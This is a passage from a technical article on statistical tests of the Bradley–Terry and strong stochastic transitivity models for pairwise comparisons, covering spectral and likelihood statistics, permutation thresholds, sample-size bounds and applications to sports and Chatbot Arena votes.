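For each compared pair of items i and j, the deviation from the Bradley–Terry model can be measured as (π_i + π_j) times the difference between the true win probability and the one that the stationary shares π_i and π_j imply. This deviation is zero for every compared pair exactly when the model holds.

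In the 70/70/70 case, with the common factor d omitted, the marker leaves A at a rate of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and arrives from each of the others at a rate of 0.7. Departures must equal arrivals, so 0.6 π_A = 0.7 (1 − π_A), which gives π_A = 0.7/1.3 ≈ 0.538. For C the equation is 1.4 π_C = 0.3 (1 − π_C), so π_C = 0.3/1.7 ≈ 0.176. The remainder is π_B ≈ 0.285.

| Pair | True win rate | Win rate implied by π | π_i + π_j | Residual |
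|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 65.4% | 0.824 | 0.038 |
| B over C | 70% | 61.8% | 0.462 | 0.038 |
| A over C | 70% | 75.3% | 0.715 | −0.038 |

The implied win rates differ slightly from the maximum-likelihood ones (64%, 64% and 76%) because the two methods give different score estimates when the model is false.

All three residuals must have the same size. When p_ij + p_ji = 1, the residual equals π_j p_ij − π_i p_ji, which is the net traffic from j to i. Each item here has only two neighbours, and the marker arrives at each item as often as it leaves, so the net traffic is the same at every step of the loop C → B → A → C. With more items there are many loops, and the residuals can differ.

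Over the six ordered pairs, the squared residuals add up to 6 × 0.038² ≈ 0.0087. Makur and Singh convert such a sum into a distance from the model by taking its square root and dividing by n times the largest π. Here the result is 0.058, close to the six percentage points that separate these probabilities from the nearest Bradley–Terry model. Their theorem guarantees agreement only up to constant factors, so a match this close is partly luck.

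### Estimating the sum of squared residuals

An analyst must estimate the probabilities from counts. Let W be the number of times i beat j in k comparisons. The observed rates W/k define an empirical chain, and its stationary probabilities π̂ estimate π.

Putting W/k and π̂ into the residuals and squaring them would turn random error into apparent misfit. The expected value of (W/k)² is p² + p(1 − p)/k, so every pair adds a positive amount even if the model is true. With many evenly matched items, this excess adds up to about 1/k over all ordered pairs. The test must distinguish between sums of order 1/(nk), so with 100 items the bias would be about a hundred times larger than the misfit it must detect.

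The remedy is to estimate p² from pairs of different votes. Of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different votes, W(W − 1) consist of two wins for i. Two independent votes both go to i with probability p², so

W(W − 1) / (k(k − 1))

has expected value exactly p², however small k is. Expanding the squared residual and using this estimate for p² gives the statistic

T = Σ [ (π̂_i + π̂_j)² W(W − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + π̂_i² − 2 π̂_i (π̂_i + π̂_j) W/k ],

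where the sum runs over ordered pairs. If the analyst has only one count per pair, each pair's term appears twice with the same value.

When a pair has only one comparison (k = 1), there are no two votes to compare and the fraction becomes 0/0, so T leaves the pair out. It is also impossible to tell from a single vote whether a pair is even or a fair coin toss has made it completely one-sided, because both cases produce the same distribution of results.

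If the 70/70/70 win rates for A, B and C come from 100 comparisons per pair, the fraction is 70 × 69/9,900 = 0.4879 instead of 0.49. The correction lowers the sum from 0.0087 to T ≈ 0.0027.

If the Bradley–Terry model fitted to these counts were true, T would average about −0.004 rather than zero, so the test needs a threshold that takes this into account. The expected value of T would equal the sum of squared residuals if π were known, but π̂ is fitted to the same votes, which already removes much of the random error that the correction then subtracts.

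### What the conditions prevent

For a complete design with k comparisons per pair, the proofs use a threshold of the form γ/(nk). The probability of rejecting a true model falls exponentially as γ rises, apart from a remainder of order 1/n³. The test rarely fails to reject a false model once the separation is a large enough multiple of 1/√(nk). Both error bounds contain unspecified constants and depend on conditions that small or uneven datasets can violate.

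**Win probabilities must stay away from 0 and 1.** The marker rarely leaves an item that hardly ever loses. If one item has beaten every other item in every comparison, its π̂ is 1 and the rest are 0. Every term of T is then zero, even if the other items form clear cycles. An analyst should remove such an item before running the test.

**The graph must be well connected.** For any division of the items into two groups, the marker must cross between the groups reasonably often. Otherwise, the split of π̂'s total between the groups depends on only a few comparisons, and errors in those comparisons affect every item. The number of comparisons the theorem requires grows as 1/ξ⁴, where ξ measures this connectivity. Halving ξ therefore multiplies the requirement by 16 once it exceeds the minimum of two.

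Real schedules can have bottlenecks, where part of the comparison graph is only weakly connected to the rest. Fang and colleagues computed the normalised spectral gap, which is close to zero for such graphs. The gap was 0.053 for professional men's tennis and between 0.359 and 0.665 for three other comparison graphs, one of them simulated.

**The numbers of opponents and the stationary probabilities must be roughly even.** If one item has hundreds of opponents and another has three, the marker leaves the second item very slowly, because d depends on the item with the most opponents. A wide spread in π makes the test less sensitive to errors between weak items. T multiplies each squared error in a win probability by (π_i + π_j)², so if two items' π are a tenth as large, the same error gets a hundredth of the weight. Bounding the ratio between π values limits this difference.

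When the win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, complete designs always meet the conditions on connectivity and evenness, and random designs meet them with high probability if they include each pair independently with a large enough probability, of order (log n)/n. A complete design needs on the order of kn² comparisons in total, while such a random design needs on the order of kn log n. Makur and Singh point out that this matches the number needed to estimate the scores.

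The main theorem also requires the maximum number of opponents to be at least (log n)⁴. Taken literally, this excludes a complete design with 100 items, since (log 100)⁴ is about 450, and complete designs satisfy it only from roughly 5,500 items. A weaker version requires only log n opponents, but its threshold is slightly larger. These results describe growth rates, so an analyst with a hundred items still has to compute the threshold.

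### Finding the threshold by reversing cycles

Makur and Singh offer two ways to do this. In the simpler one, the empirical quantile method, they draw many sets of random scores, simulate data from each with the same numbers of comparisons as in the real data, and take the 95th percentile of T. This resembles the parametric bootstrap but uses random scores instead of fitted ones.

The other method shuffles the real data by reversing loops of results, which leaves their probability unchanged if the Bradley–Terry model is true:

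1. Pick an item at random, and pick one of its comparisons at random.
2. If the opponent won, move to the opponent. If not, pick again from the same item.
3. Continue in the same way until the path returns to the starting item.
4. Reverse every result on the path. For example, "B beat A, C beat B, A beat C" becomes "A beat B, B beat C, C beat A".
5. Repeat many times, then compute T for the shuffled data.

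If the data record home and away comparisons separately, a second shuffle pools each pair's home and away results and randomly reassigns them to the two sets. The threshold is the 95th percentile of T over many shuffled datasets.

Each item on a loop wins once and loses once, both before and after the reversal, so the shuffle preserves every item's total wins and the number of comparisons in every pair. Under Bradley–Terry with no order effect, the probability of a set of votes depends only on those win totals and the schedule, so all the datasets the shuffle can reach are equally likely. This holds whatever the items' scores are, so the threshold can be set without estimating them.

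The 70/70/70 counts are small enough to compute the permutation p-value exactly. The win totals are 140, 100 and 60. With these totals fixed, if A beats B u times, then B must also beat C u times, and A must beat C 140 − u times. Weighting each u by the number of ways the votes could produce it gives a distribution centred near 64. T is at least as large as the observed value when u is 70 or more, or 58 or less. The total probability of these values is the p-value, about 0.038. It is higher than the chi-square test's 0.024 mainly because u takes only whole-number values and the full probability of u = 70 is included. Both tests reject at the 5% level.

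The analyst should reverse many loops between recorded values of T, because a few reversals change only a few votes and would leave consecutive values nearly the same. Makur and Singh used n reversals each time and left the theory of this permutation test to future work.

### Experiments with the spectral test

Makur and Singh compared the two thresholds on simulated Bradley–Terry data with 10 to 100 items and k of 12, 24 or 36. They used 200 sets of random strengths and both complete and sparse random designs. The two thresholds agreed closely. Both were roughly proportional to 1/(nk), as the theory predicts.

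They then simulated data for up to 100 items in which every stronger item beats every weaker one 72% of the time, as in the 70/70/70 pattern but with a slightly larger advantage. The full shuffle gave about the same threshold as for true Bradley–Terry data, so reversing loops removes the misfit. Shuffling only the order of presentation leaves the misfit in place, and it gave a threshold close to the 95th percentile of T itself, which would make the test almost useless.

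Makur and Singh also simulated rare departures, dividing 32 to 128 items into two halves and giving each item one special opponent in the other half. In those match-ups one side won with probability 1/2 + η, with η between 0.16 and 0.32, and all other contests were even. With 128 items, fewer than 1% of the pairs were special. With k = 12, whether the two error rates added up to more than 1/2 depended on η and hardly at all on n. Adding items makes each special match-up a smaller part of the data, but it also adds more special match-ups, and their combined effect on T grows as fast as its random variation.

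Makur and Singh used real data from two sports. For cricket, they took one-day internationals from 1999 to 2017, kept the eight teams that had met most often, and removed ties, draws and matches on neutral ground. They computed T for the most recent year, the most recent two years, and so on. T was above the threshold for most of these periods. For 15 American football teams from 2001 to 2016, the model fitted much better over short periods and failed over long ones. The two kinds of threshold agreed in both sports.

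Neither result is clear evidence of cycles. The cricket data kept home and away matches separate, so home advantage alone could cause a rejection, and Makur and Singh think it explains part of this one. An analyst would need to add the home parameter h and test again to learn whether one score per team is enough. For football, they suggest that the teams' strengths changed over the years. That is plausible, but longer periods also contain more games, which would make a small misfit detectable even if it had been there all along.

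### Testing Thurstone's model and other choices of F

The random walk applies only to the logistic curve, because it is reversible exactly when the product rule holds. For a general F, Makur and Singh instead measure misfit against a fitted model. They choose the scores ŝ that maximise a likelihood in which every compared pair has equal weight, however many votes it received. Even if the model is false, some set of scores fits the true probabilities best by this likelihood, and they prove that its distance from those probabilities is within a constant factor of the smallest possible distance.

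The statistic has the same form as before, with a fitted probability F_ij = F(ŝ_i − ŝ_j) and without the weights π:

T_F = Σ [ W(W − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + F_ij² − 2 F_ij W/k ].

Makur and Singh split each pair's votes in half, fit the scores on one half and compute T_F on the other, so W and k here refer only to the second half. A pair needs at least three votes to contribute, one for fitting and two for testing.

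The split keeps the random errors in ŝ independent of the errors in the test votes. Given ŝ, the expected value of T_F is therefore exactly the sum of squared differences between the true and fitted probabilities. This sum is positive even when the model holds, because ŝ contains estimation error. In the 70/70/70 case with 100 votes per pair, misfit contributes 0.0215 to the sum, and estimation error from fitting on 50 of those votes contributes roughly 0.017 with or without misfit. The threshold has to allow for the contribution from estimation error, which is of order n/k.

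This test also requires win probabilities away from 0 and 1. F must not be too steep, so that a small error in a score can't cause a large error in a probability. The logarithm of F must also curve downwards by at least a fixed amount over the range of possible score gaps, which gives the likelihood a single, well-defined peak. The logistic and Gaussian curves satisfy both conditions on F, but the flat F that reproduces the 70/70/70 case does not, because very different scores would fit equally well.

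In return, the test does not require the conditions on connectivity and evenness. Its upper bound on the critical threshold holds even for a disconnected graph. The separate parts of such a graph cannot be placed on one scale, but the data within each part can still contradict the model.

### Checking the result as votes arrive

Leaderboards and sports leagues add results continuously, so an analyst may want to test after every batch and stop at the first rejection. An ordinary 5% test used this way would reject a true model far more than 5% of the time. Makur and Singh prove bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once. The analyst fits the scores on k₁ rounds of comparisons, computes T_F on the next k rounds, and updates it as k grows. If the model is true, the probability that T_F ever exceeds its bound, for any k ≥ 2, is at most a chosen small number.

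The proof uses the fact that T_F is an average over pairs of votes. Given the first k + 1 votes without their order, the best prediction of the average over the first k is the average over all k + 1. The sequence therefore has no drift when read backwards, which limits how far it can stray at any time.

Repeated looks at the data increase the bound only a little. The bound depends on k partly through log(3.5 (log₂ k)²/ν), where ν is part of the permitted error. For ν = 0.05, this factor rises only from about 6.6 at k = 10 to 8.8 at k = 1,000. But one term of the bound, of order n/k₁, comes from the original fit and doesn't shrink as more test votes arrive. The bounds favour an even split between fitting and testing for complete designs, and a larger share for fitting if the comparisons form a single ring.

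These bounds also contain unknown constants. Makur and Singh estimate by simulation that one of them is about 0.45, and approximate the rest of the threshold from the normal distribution of the fitted scores. The resulting threshold is close to the one from the empirical quantile method. That method took less than five minutes on an ordinary processor for up to 60 items, so it is the easier choice for a single test at a fixed sample size.

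### Experiments with different choice functions

In simulations with 15 to 55 items, the scaled threshold for complete designs was almost the same under the logistic and Gaussian curves. It also barely changed when Makur and Singh replaced evenly spread random scores with scores in two separate clusters.

Makur and Singh then tested both curves on votes from Chatbot Arena. They ranked the language models by how often they appeared in the data and took the top 5, 7, 9 and so on up to 21. They used at most 200 votes per pair, dropped pairs with fewer than 30, and kept track of which answer came first. The result depends on how the votes are split, so they repeated the test over many random splits. Under either curve, T_F was above the threshold in about 10% of the splits for small groups and about 60% for 21 models. They conclude that both curves suit groups of about nine language models, for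 example in a leaderboard with several tiers.

All the splits reuse the same votes, so the 60% mostly shows how sensitive the verdict is to the split. They read it as an estimate of the test's power, and the remaining 40% as the chance that the data lie within normal variation from the model, but neither reading is safe. The preference for nine models is also doubtful. A larger group gives the test more pairs and therefore more power, so the same departure could be present among the top nine and go undetected. Because the data kept the order of the answers, a habit of favouring the first answer would also count as misfit.

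The results for basketball were similar. For the 12 teams with the most games since 2002, both curves fitted the data over short periods, but the test rejected both curves increasingly strongly as the period grew. Switching from the logistic to the Gaussian curve did not fix the poor fit in either dataset, as expected given how similar their predictions are.

In one experiment on complete designs with 10 comparisons per ordered pair and small departures from Bradley–Terry, the likelihood test with split data did about as well as the spectral test over 400 trials. The likelihood test without splitting had a lower total error than both. The proofs require splitting, but it leaves only half the votes for measuring misfit. If the analyst simulates the threshold, it makes sense to use all the votes both to fit the model and to measure misfit, and to apply the same procedure to the simulated data.

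### Choosing between these tests and a bootstrapped chi-square

Neither paper's experiments include a chi-square test. Makur and Singh say they chose their spectral statistic because chi-square statistics are hard to analyse sharply, so their guarantees don't show that a bootstrapped chi-square test is less powerful. For a few dozen items with at least moderate counts, the bootstrapped test is still the natural first choice. It can include an order effect or other extra parameters without new theory, uses every vote, and gives residuals that are easy to read.

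The spectral test suits data with hundreds of items, only a few votes per pair and a dense, even schedule. For each simulated or shuffled dataset, it requires one set of stationary probabilities instead of a full likelihood fit. The permutation threshold is useful when the analyst doesn't trust the fitted scores enough to simulate from them. T doesn't divide by the binomial variance, so a single upset in a lopsided pair can't dominate it as it can dominate X². But T gives little weight to pairs of weak items, so X² or the likelihood test is a better choice if the suspected cycles are near the bottom of the ranking.

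The likelihood test is better than the spectral test when the graph has bottlenecks, when some items have far more opponents than others, or when the analyst wants to test Thurstone's model. The version of the likelihood test with bounds at every sample size is the only one of the three that allows repeated checks without a further correction. For a single check at a fixed sample size, a bootstrapped chi-square can also test Thurstone's model if the analyst fits and simulates with the Gaussian curve.

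Like the bootstrap, the spectral and likelihood tests don't correct for dependence between votes. They rely directly on independence because they estimate p² from pairs of votes. If two votes on the same pair of items have a correlation of 0.2, the expected value of W(W − 1)/(k(k − 1)) is p² + 0.2 p(1 − p), and collecting more votes with the same correlation does not reduce the bias. When the data identify the voters, an analyst can avoid most of the problem by keeping one randomly chosen vote per voter on each pair of items, as long as at least two votes per pair remain.

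## How many comparisons a test of Bradley–Terry needs

### Power in the 70/70/70 case

In the 70/70/70 case, a chi-square test at the 5% level needs about 155 comparisons per pair to reject Bradley–Terry 80% of the time. With 100 comparisons per pair, it rejects about 61% of the time. With five, it rejects about 8% of the time, hardly more than the 5% rate at which it rejects a true model.

When the model is false and the counts are large, G² approximately follows a noncentral chi-square distribution. With 1 degree of freedom, this is the distribution of (Z + √λ)², where Z is a standard normal variable and λ, the noncentrality parameter, measures the misfit. λ is the value of G² computed from counts that match the true win rates exactly. The earlier example, with 70 wins out of 100 in each pair, matches true win rates of 70%, so λ is 5.06 when k = 100. For these win rates, λ is proportional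 to k, so λ = 0.0506k.

The test rejects when G² exceeds 3.84, or equivalently when Z + √λ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The lower tail hardly matters here. A standard normal variable exceeds −0.84 with probability 80%, so the power reaches 80% when

√λ = 1.96 + 0.84, or λ ≈ 7.85.

Dividing 7.85 by 0.0506 gives k ≈ 155. For 90% power, λ must be 10.5 and k about 208.

The same calculation works for any three win rates.

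| A over B | B over C | A over C | Error in each fitted win rate | k for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 80% | 2 points | 1,300 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 6 points | 155 |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 63 |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 10 points | 65 |

Because λ grows with the square of the misfit, halving the misfit roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. In the 70/70/80 case, A beats C only 4.5 percentage points less often than the product rule predicts, and detecting this difference takes about 3,900 comparisons in total among the three items.

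### The critical threshold for many items

With more items, each pair needs fewer comparisons. Suppose all pairs are close to even and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry probabilities miss the true ones by ε, as a root-mean-square. Misfit then adds about 4kε² per pair to Pearson's X². A complete graph has about n²/2 pairs, so the total is about 2n²kε². The random variation in X² grows more slowly. Its standard deviation is the square root of twice the degrees of freedom, which is about n. At the 5% level, 80% power requires the misfit to add about 2.5 standard deviations, so

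k ≈ 1.25/(nε²).

Makur and Singh prove that, on a complete graph, the critical threshold is of order 1/√(nk), meaning that it lies between two fixed multiples of 1/√(nk). They obtain the upper bound from their spectral statistic and the lower bound from an argument that covers every possible test, so no test can do better than the spectral test by more than a constant factor. They later proved the same result for generalized Thurstone models, using the likelihood statistic.

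Therefore, k must be of order 1/(nε²) to detect a separation of ε. With n = 100 and ε = 0.05, this is 4 times a constant that the theorems do not specify. The chi-square calculation gives a constant near 1.25, and so a k of about 5, but it applies only to one test and nearly even pairs, and it relies on a large-count approximation that is doubtful at five votes per pair. Five votes on each of 4,950 pairs is almost 25,000 votes in total, compared with 465 for the three items in the 70/70/70 case.

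### Why the constants must come from simulation

The constants in the proofs are far too pessimistic to plan with. One condition in the main theorem for the spectral test requires k to be at least

c h (log n)/(d_max ξ⁴),

where c is unknown, h bounds the ratio between the largest and smallest stationary probabilities, d_max is the maximum number of opponents and ξ measures connectivity. For a complete design with all win probabilities between 10% and 90%, the general formulas in Makur and Singh give h = 81 and ξ ≈ 0.0003. With 100 items, the condition then asks for about 400 trillion comparisons per pair, times c. They point out that a more direct argument gives better constants for complete designs, and that worst-case constants may be too large to use when n or k is small.

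An analyst can find the required k by simulating the planned study. The analyst first chooses a departure from Bradley–Terry that would matter, such as one group of items beating another ten percentage points more often than their scores imply. Each simulation draws votes from those probabilities on the planned schedule and runs the whole test, including its bootstrap or permutation threshold. The analyst raises k until the test rejects in 80% of simulations.

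Simulation also handles unequal numbers of comparisons, which the theorems for a fixed k don't. However, a simulation's result applies only to the departures the analyst tried. The critical threshold refers to the departure of a given size that is hardest to detect, so it makes sense to simulate several patterns, including one like the following.

### A departure that is hard to find

Makur and Singh prove the lower bound using the same rare departures as in their simulations. A hidden matching pairs each item in the first half of the set with one in the second half, and the item from the first half wins each of these n/2 contests with probability 1/2 + η. All other contests are even, and under the null hypothesis every contest is even. Only about one pair in n has a win probability other than 1/2, so the separation is about η/√n.

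If the matching were known, a test could pool the votes from all n/2 special pairs and detect a very small η. But the test must work for all (n/2)! possible matchings. Makur and Singh therefore compare the null distribution of the data with the average of its distributions under the alternative, taken over all matchings. If the two are nearly the same, any test will either reject a true null too often or often fail to reject for at least one matching.

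They measure the difference between the two distributions by the chi-square divergence, D. To compute it, draw two matchings independently at random and let B be the number of pairs they share. With k comparisons per pair,

1 + D = the average of (1 + 4η²)^(kB).

Only shared pairs matter because, for every other pair, at least one of the two matchings leaves the contest even. Each item in the first half has the same partner in both matchings with probability 2/n, and there are n/2 such items, so the matchings share one pair on average for any n. Adding items therefore doesn't make the distributions much easier to tell apart. If kη² is small, D is small and no test can succeed. Since ε is about η/√n, this condition is the same as nkε² being small.

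For any test, the two worst-case error probabilities add up to at least 1 − √D/2. If the special contests have a 60% favourite and each pair has 13 comparisons, D is at most 0.94 and the sum is at least 0.51, even with a million items. By the large-count approximation, Pearson's test needs about 67 comparisons per pair to bring the sum down to 1/2. The minimum for this pattern is therefore between 13 and roughly 67 comparisons per pair, a range that spans a factor of about five.

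### One deviant pair

Small departures in many pairs add up because their total effect on X² grows with the number of pairs, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. When a single pair departs from the model, the other pairs add random variation to X² but no misfit. If that pair's win probability is off by Δ, the separation ε for the whole matrix is only about √2 Δ/n. Substituting this into 1/(nε²) shows that the general guarantee requires k of order n/Δ².

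If the analyst chooses which pair to test before seeing the votes, k only needs to be of order 1/Δ², because a test of one extra parameter has 1 degree of freedom. Only the chosen pair needs that many votes, as long as the other pairs have enough to determine the scores.

With 100 items, suppose one contest that should be even is actually 70–30. Three ways of testing then require very different amounts of data for 80% power at the 5% level:

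| Test | λ required | Comparisons of the deviant pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's X² over all pairs | 250 | 1,560 |
| Largest residual, corrected for 4,950 pairs | 28 | 173 |
| Parameter for a pair named beforehand | 7.85 | 49 |

The test in the middle row can be used without knowing which pair is deviant. It rejects if any standardised residual is significant at the 0.05/4,950 level, and the number of comparisons it needs grows with log n instead of n. This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to the departures that are hardest to detect at a given separation, because a single large departure is not among them. When a few odd match-ups seem more likely than a general misfit, testing the largest residual is much more efficient than using X² alone.

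### Incomplete comparison graphs

Less is known when many pairs are missing. Makur and Singh prove an upper bound of order 1/√(nk) on the critical threshold for any graph, but their lower bounds match it only when the graph is complete. The table compares these bounds with the chi-square calculation, which assumes large counts and uses the graph only to set the degrees of freedom.

| Comparison graph | Upper bound | Lower bound | Chi-square calculation |
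|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1/√(nk) | 1/√(nk) | 1/√(nk) |
| Same fixed number of opponents for every item (three or more) | 1/√(nk) | 1/√(n²k) | 1/√(n^(3/2) k) |
| Square grid with opposite edges joined | 1/√(nk) | 1/√(n^(7/4) k) | 1/√(n^(3/2) k) |
| Single ring | 1/√(nk) | 1/√(n²k) | 1/√(n²k) |

The threshold depends on k in the same way in all three columns, but the columns differ in how much additional items help. For a ring of 50 items, the upper and lower bounds on the required k differ by a factor of 50, ignoring constants.

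The ε in these bounds can be much smaller than the typical misfit on a compared pair when the graph is sparse. Makur and Singh divide the total misfit by n on every graph, even if most of the n² entries belong to pairs that nobody compared. In a ring of 50 items where every compared pair is off by five percentage points, ε is only 0.01.

Makur and Singh prove their lower bounds by dividing the graph into loops that share no pairs. A departure from Bradley–Terry can run around each loop in either direction. It is harder to detect across many short loops than around one long loop, because the test has to combine evidence from loops whose directions are unknown. A ring has only one loop, which is why they attribute the gap there to their lower bound.

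For large counts, however, the lower bound for a ring seems to be the right one. If each of 50 items beats the next 55% of the time, the log-odds around the ring add up to about 10, whereas under Bradley–Terry they would add up to zero. With 16 comparisons per pair, the sum has a standard error of about 3.5, which gives roughly 80% power. The likelihood test with split data does worse because its threshold must allow for estimation error of order n/k.

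The lower bound for the grid can probably be improved. Its current value matches what the theorem gives when the grid is divided into rows and columns, each a loop of √n items. If √n is even, the same grid can be divided into loops of four items, which are the black squares of a chessboard pattern. With this division, the theorem appears to give a lower bound of 1/√(n^(3/2) k), the same order as the chi-square calculation.

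### Testing compared with estimating the scores

On a complete graph, testing the model and estimating its scores take similar amounts of data. Makur and Singh show that the squared errors in the estimated score gaps sum to order n/k over all compared pairs. A complete graph has about n²/2 pairs, so the typical squared error per pair is of order 1/(nk), as is the squared critical threshold. With 100 nearly even items and five votes per pair, the fitted win rates have a typical error of about three percentage points, and the chi-square test can detect a misfit of about five points.

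k can therefore stay fixed as n grows, and both the relative error in the scores and the critical threshold will still shrink towards zero. But Makur and Singh note that, with k fixed, the critical threshold is of order 1/√n, the same order as the departure that can make the model's ranking differ from the Borda ranking. So the data that produced the ranking may be barely enough, or not enough, to detect a departure that matters for it.

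Estimating every win probability separately takes far more data than testing the model. With five votes on an evenly matched pair, the observed win rate has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The test can still detect a misfit of five percentage points because it uses only the total misfit over thousands of pairs.

On a ring, it can be much easier to reject the model than to estimate its scores. In the example with 50 items and 16 comparisons per pair, the estimated score gap between items on opposite sides has a standard error of about 1.8, enough to change the odds by a factor of six.

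### Choices from larger menus

Bradley–Terry is the two-option case of the multinomial logit model, in which the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the available options. This model implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is available. If people choose tea twice as often as coffee, then under the model they must still do so when lemonade is also offered.

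*Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that any general test of this condition with low worst-case error needs a number of samples exponential in the number of alternatives. The proof represents the choice data as a bipartite graph, divides the graph into cycles and counts the ways to direct the edges so that the same number enter and leave each vertex.

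The exponential requirement comes from the number of possible menus, so it does not apply to pairwise data. Twenty items form 190 pairs but more than a million menus of two or more. A general alternative can assign different choice probabilities to every menu, while the logit model has 19 free parameters. According to Makur and Singh, Seshadri and Ugander's lower bound for pairwise data on a complete graph has the same order in n and k as the one for Bradley–Terry. However, separation is measured differently in the two results, and Seshadri and Ugander focus on limits rather than providing a test that reaches them. For a single ring, Makur and Singh improve the earlier lower bound from 1/√(n³k) to 1/√(n²k).

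### Modelling assumptions in two-sample tests

Assumptions about the win probabilities might reduce the amount of data needed. Rastogi and colleagues studied how much such assumptions help in a related problem, testing the null hypothesis that two groups of voters, or two seasons of a league, have the same matrix of win probabilities. Their test assumes nothing about the form of the matrices. With k ≥ 2 comparisons per pair in each group, it detects a difference of ε once k is of order 1/(nε²). Answering the same question by estimating both matrices takes k of order (log n)/ε².

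If the number of comparisons varies randomly between pairs, the average can replace k, provided that this average is at most about n and not too many pairs have only one comparison. If each group has at most one comparison per pair, no test works without assuming a model, for the same reason that the spectral statistic leaves out such pairs.

Assuming weak or moderate stochastic transitivity doesn't reduce the order of k. The lower bound uses matrices with a hidden matching, a construction that Makur and Singh later adapted. These matrices satisfy moderate transitivity, so they remain possible alternatives in a test of Bradley–Terry. Testing the model on a complete graph therefore still requires k of order 1/(nε²), even if all the majorities are known to agree with one ranking.

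A hidden matching violates SST, so this argument doesn't apply if both matrices satisfy SST or follow a score model such as Bradley–Terry. For these classes, Rastogi and colleagues prove only that k must be at least of order 1/(n^(3/2) ε²). This bound is smaller than the k that suffices for their test by a factor of √n, which is ten for 100 items.

For Bradley–Terry, the smaller requirement is probably right. The win totals contain all the information about the scores, so an analyst can compare n totals between the groups instead of about n²/2 win rates. A rough calculation suggests that this needs k of order 1/(n^(3/2) ε²). But comparing totals can miss any difference that leaves them unchanged. Ignoring such differences is safe only if the model is true, so an analyst can't use this shortcut to test the model itself.

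For SST with one comparison per pair, Rastogi and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better than the assumption-free rate if the planted clique conjecture holds. This conjecture states that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect a group of much fewer than √n mutually connected vertices hidden in a random graph of n vertices. Knowing that the matrices satisfy SST might allow a better test in principle, but that test would be too slow to run for large n.

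They also applied their test to four European football leagues and found no significant difference in the teams' relative performance between two consecutive seasons. Two teams in these leagues usually meet only twice a season (k = 2). With about 20 teams, 1/√(nk) is about 0.16, so unless the constant is small, the test could have missed changes of ten percentage points or more in win probabilities.

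## Testing strong stochastic transitivity without a score model

Rejecting Bradley–Terry doesn't show whether the items have a consistent order of strength. Singh and Davidov's tests can't show this either, because their null hypothesis also assumes that items have scores. A test of SST must use SST as its null hypothesis, meaning that some order of the items makes every row and column of the win matrix monotone. If B is stronger than C, for example, every other item must do at least as well against C as against B.

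### Fitting the matrix when the order is known

Sometimes the analyst knows the order before collecting any comparisons, for instance when tasters judge which of two drinks is sweeter and the drinks differ only in sugar content. SST is then a fixed list of inequalities, and isotonic regression finds the matrix of probabilities that satisfies them and is closest to the observed rates. For a given order this is a convex problem, as Shah and colleagues point out, so standard software can solve it. The fit replaces groups of conflicting rates with their average, weighted by the number of comparisons. For win counts, weighted least squares and maximum likelihood give the same answer.

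In the 70/70/60 case, with 100 votes per pair and the order A, B, C, strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The observed 60% for A over C is below both 70% rates, so the fit pools all three rates at 66.7%. Comparing this fit with the observed rates gives G² = 2.96.

*Testing convex hypotheses on the mean of a Gaussian vector* gives tests of whether a regression function is monotone, a related problem in which the order is known.

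### Why the chi-square reference fails

Each of the n! possible orders allows a convex set of matrices, and the SST class is the union of these sets. The union is not convex, because the average of two SST matrices with different orders may violate SST. When the order is unknown, the best fit is the best of the n! isotonic fits.

The distribution of G² for the strongly stochastically transitive model depends on which of the model's inequalities are equalities in the true matrix. The analyst doesn't know this, so can't choose a reference distribution by counting degrees of freedom. If the true matrix satisfies every inequality strictly, the observed rates will too once there are enough votes, and G² will be zero. If some inequalities hold as equalities, sampling error will often make the observed rates violate them, making G² positive.

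The 70/70/70 case lies at a corner of SST, where A's rate against C equals both of the rates it must not fall below. With equal numbers of votes and large counts, G² is zero in one third of datasets, follows a chi-square distribution with 1 degree of freedom in half of them, and follows one with 2 degrees of freedom in the remaining sixth. This mixture, called a chi-bar-square distribution, has a 5% cut-off of about 3.8. For three items this corner seems to be the worst case, so an analyst can use it as the reference. The G² of 2.96 then has a p-value of about 0.08, so the test does not reject SST at the 5% level.

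By the same calculation, rejecting SST with 80% probability in the 70/70/60 case takes about 230 votes per pair. Rejecting Bradley–Terry takes 63.

### Violations in the observed rates

The mixture also implies that two thirds of datasets from the 70/70/70 case will appear to violate SST, however many votes there are. For three equally good items, the share is three quarters. This share rises quickly with the number of items. With four equally good items, the observed rates satisfy SST in about one dataset in 120, and with five, in about one in 40,000.

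Counting violations is therefore not a test. *Stochastic Transitivity*, in R Documentation, describes the R function strans, which reports how many triples violate each form of transitivity and by how much. In its example of choices between celebrities, the observed rates satisfy weak and moderate transitivity but not SST. The function gives an approximate p-value for violations of WST but not for violations of SST.

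In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2026) analyzed professional matches in the strategy game StarCraft II with a model that allows cycles. In their best predictive model, more than 70% of triples violate SST. They did not test this estimate for significance, and raw win rates among equally good players would produce a similar share by chance. Their fitted probabilities should contain less noise than raw win rates, but we can't tell from the percentage alone how many of the violations are real.

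### Choosing the order from the data

Ranking the items by their results and then treating that order as if it had been known in advance can go wrong in three ways.

Sorting creates an apparent order even where there is none. Suppose ten equally good items receive five votes per pair. After the analyst sorts them by total wins, the higher-placed item in a pair will have won about 58% of the votes on average. A test that treated the order as fixed in advance would typically give a p-value near 0.01 against the hypothesis that the higher-placed item wins half the time.

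Searching for the best-fitting order makes SST harder to reject. With three equal items, the observed rates satisfy SST in a prescribed order in only about one in 24 datasets, but in some order in one in four. The worst-case cut-off is therefore higher for a prescribed order (about 6.3) than for one found by searching (about 3.8). If 200 votes per pair give rates of 70/70/60%, G² is 5.9. For an order found by searching, the correct reference distribution gives p ≈ 0.016, but the one for a known order would give p ≈ 0.06.

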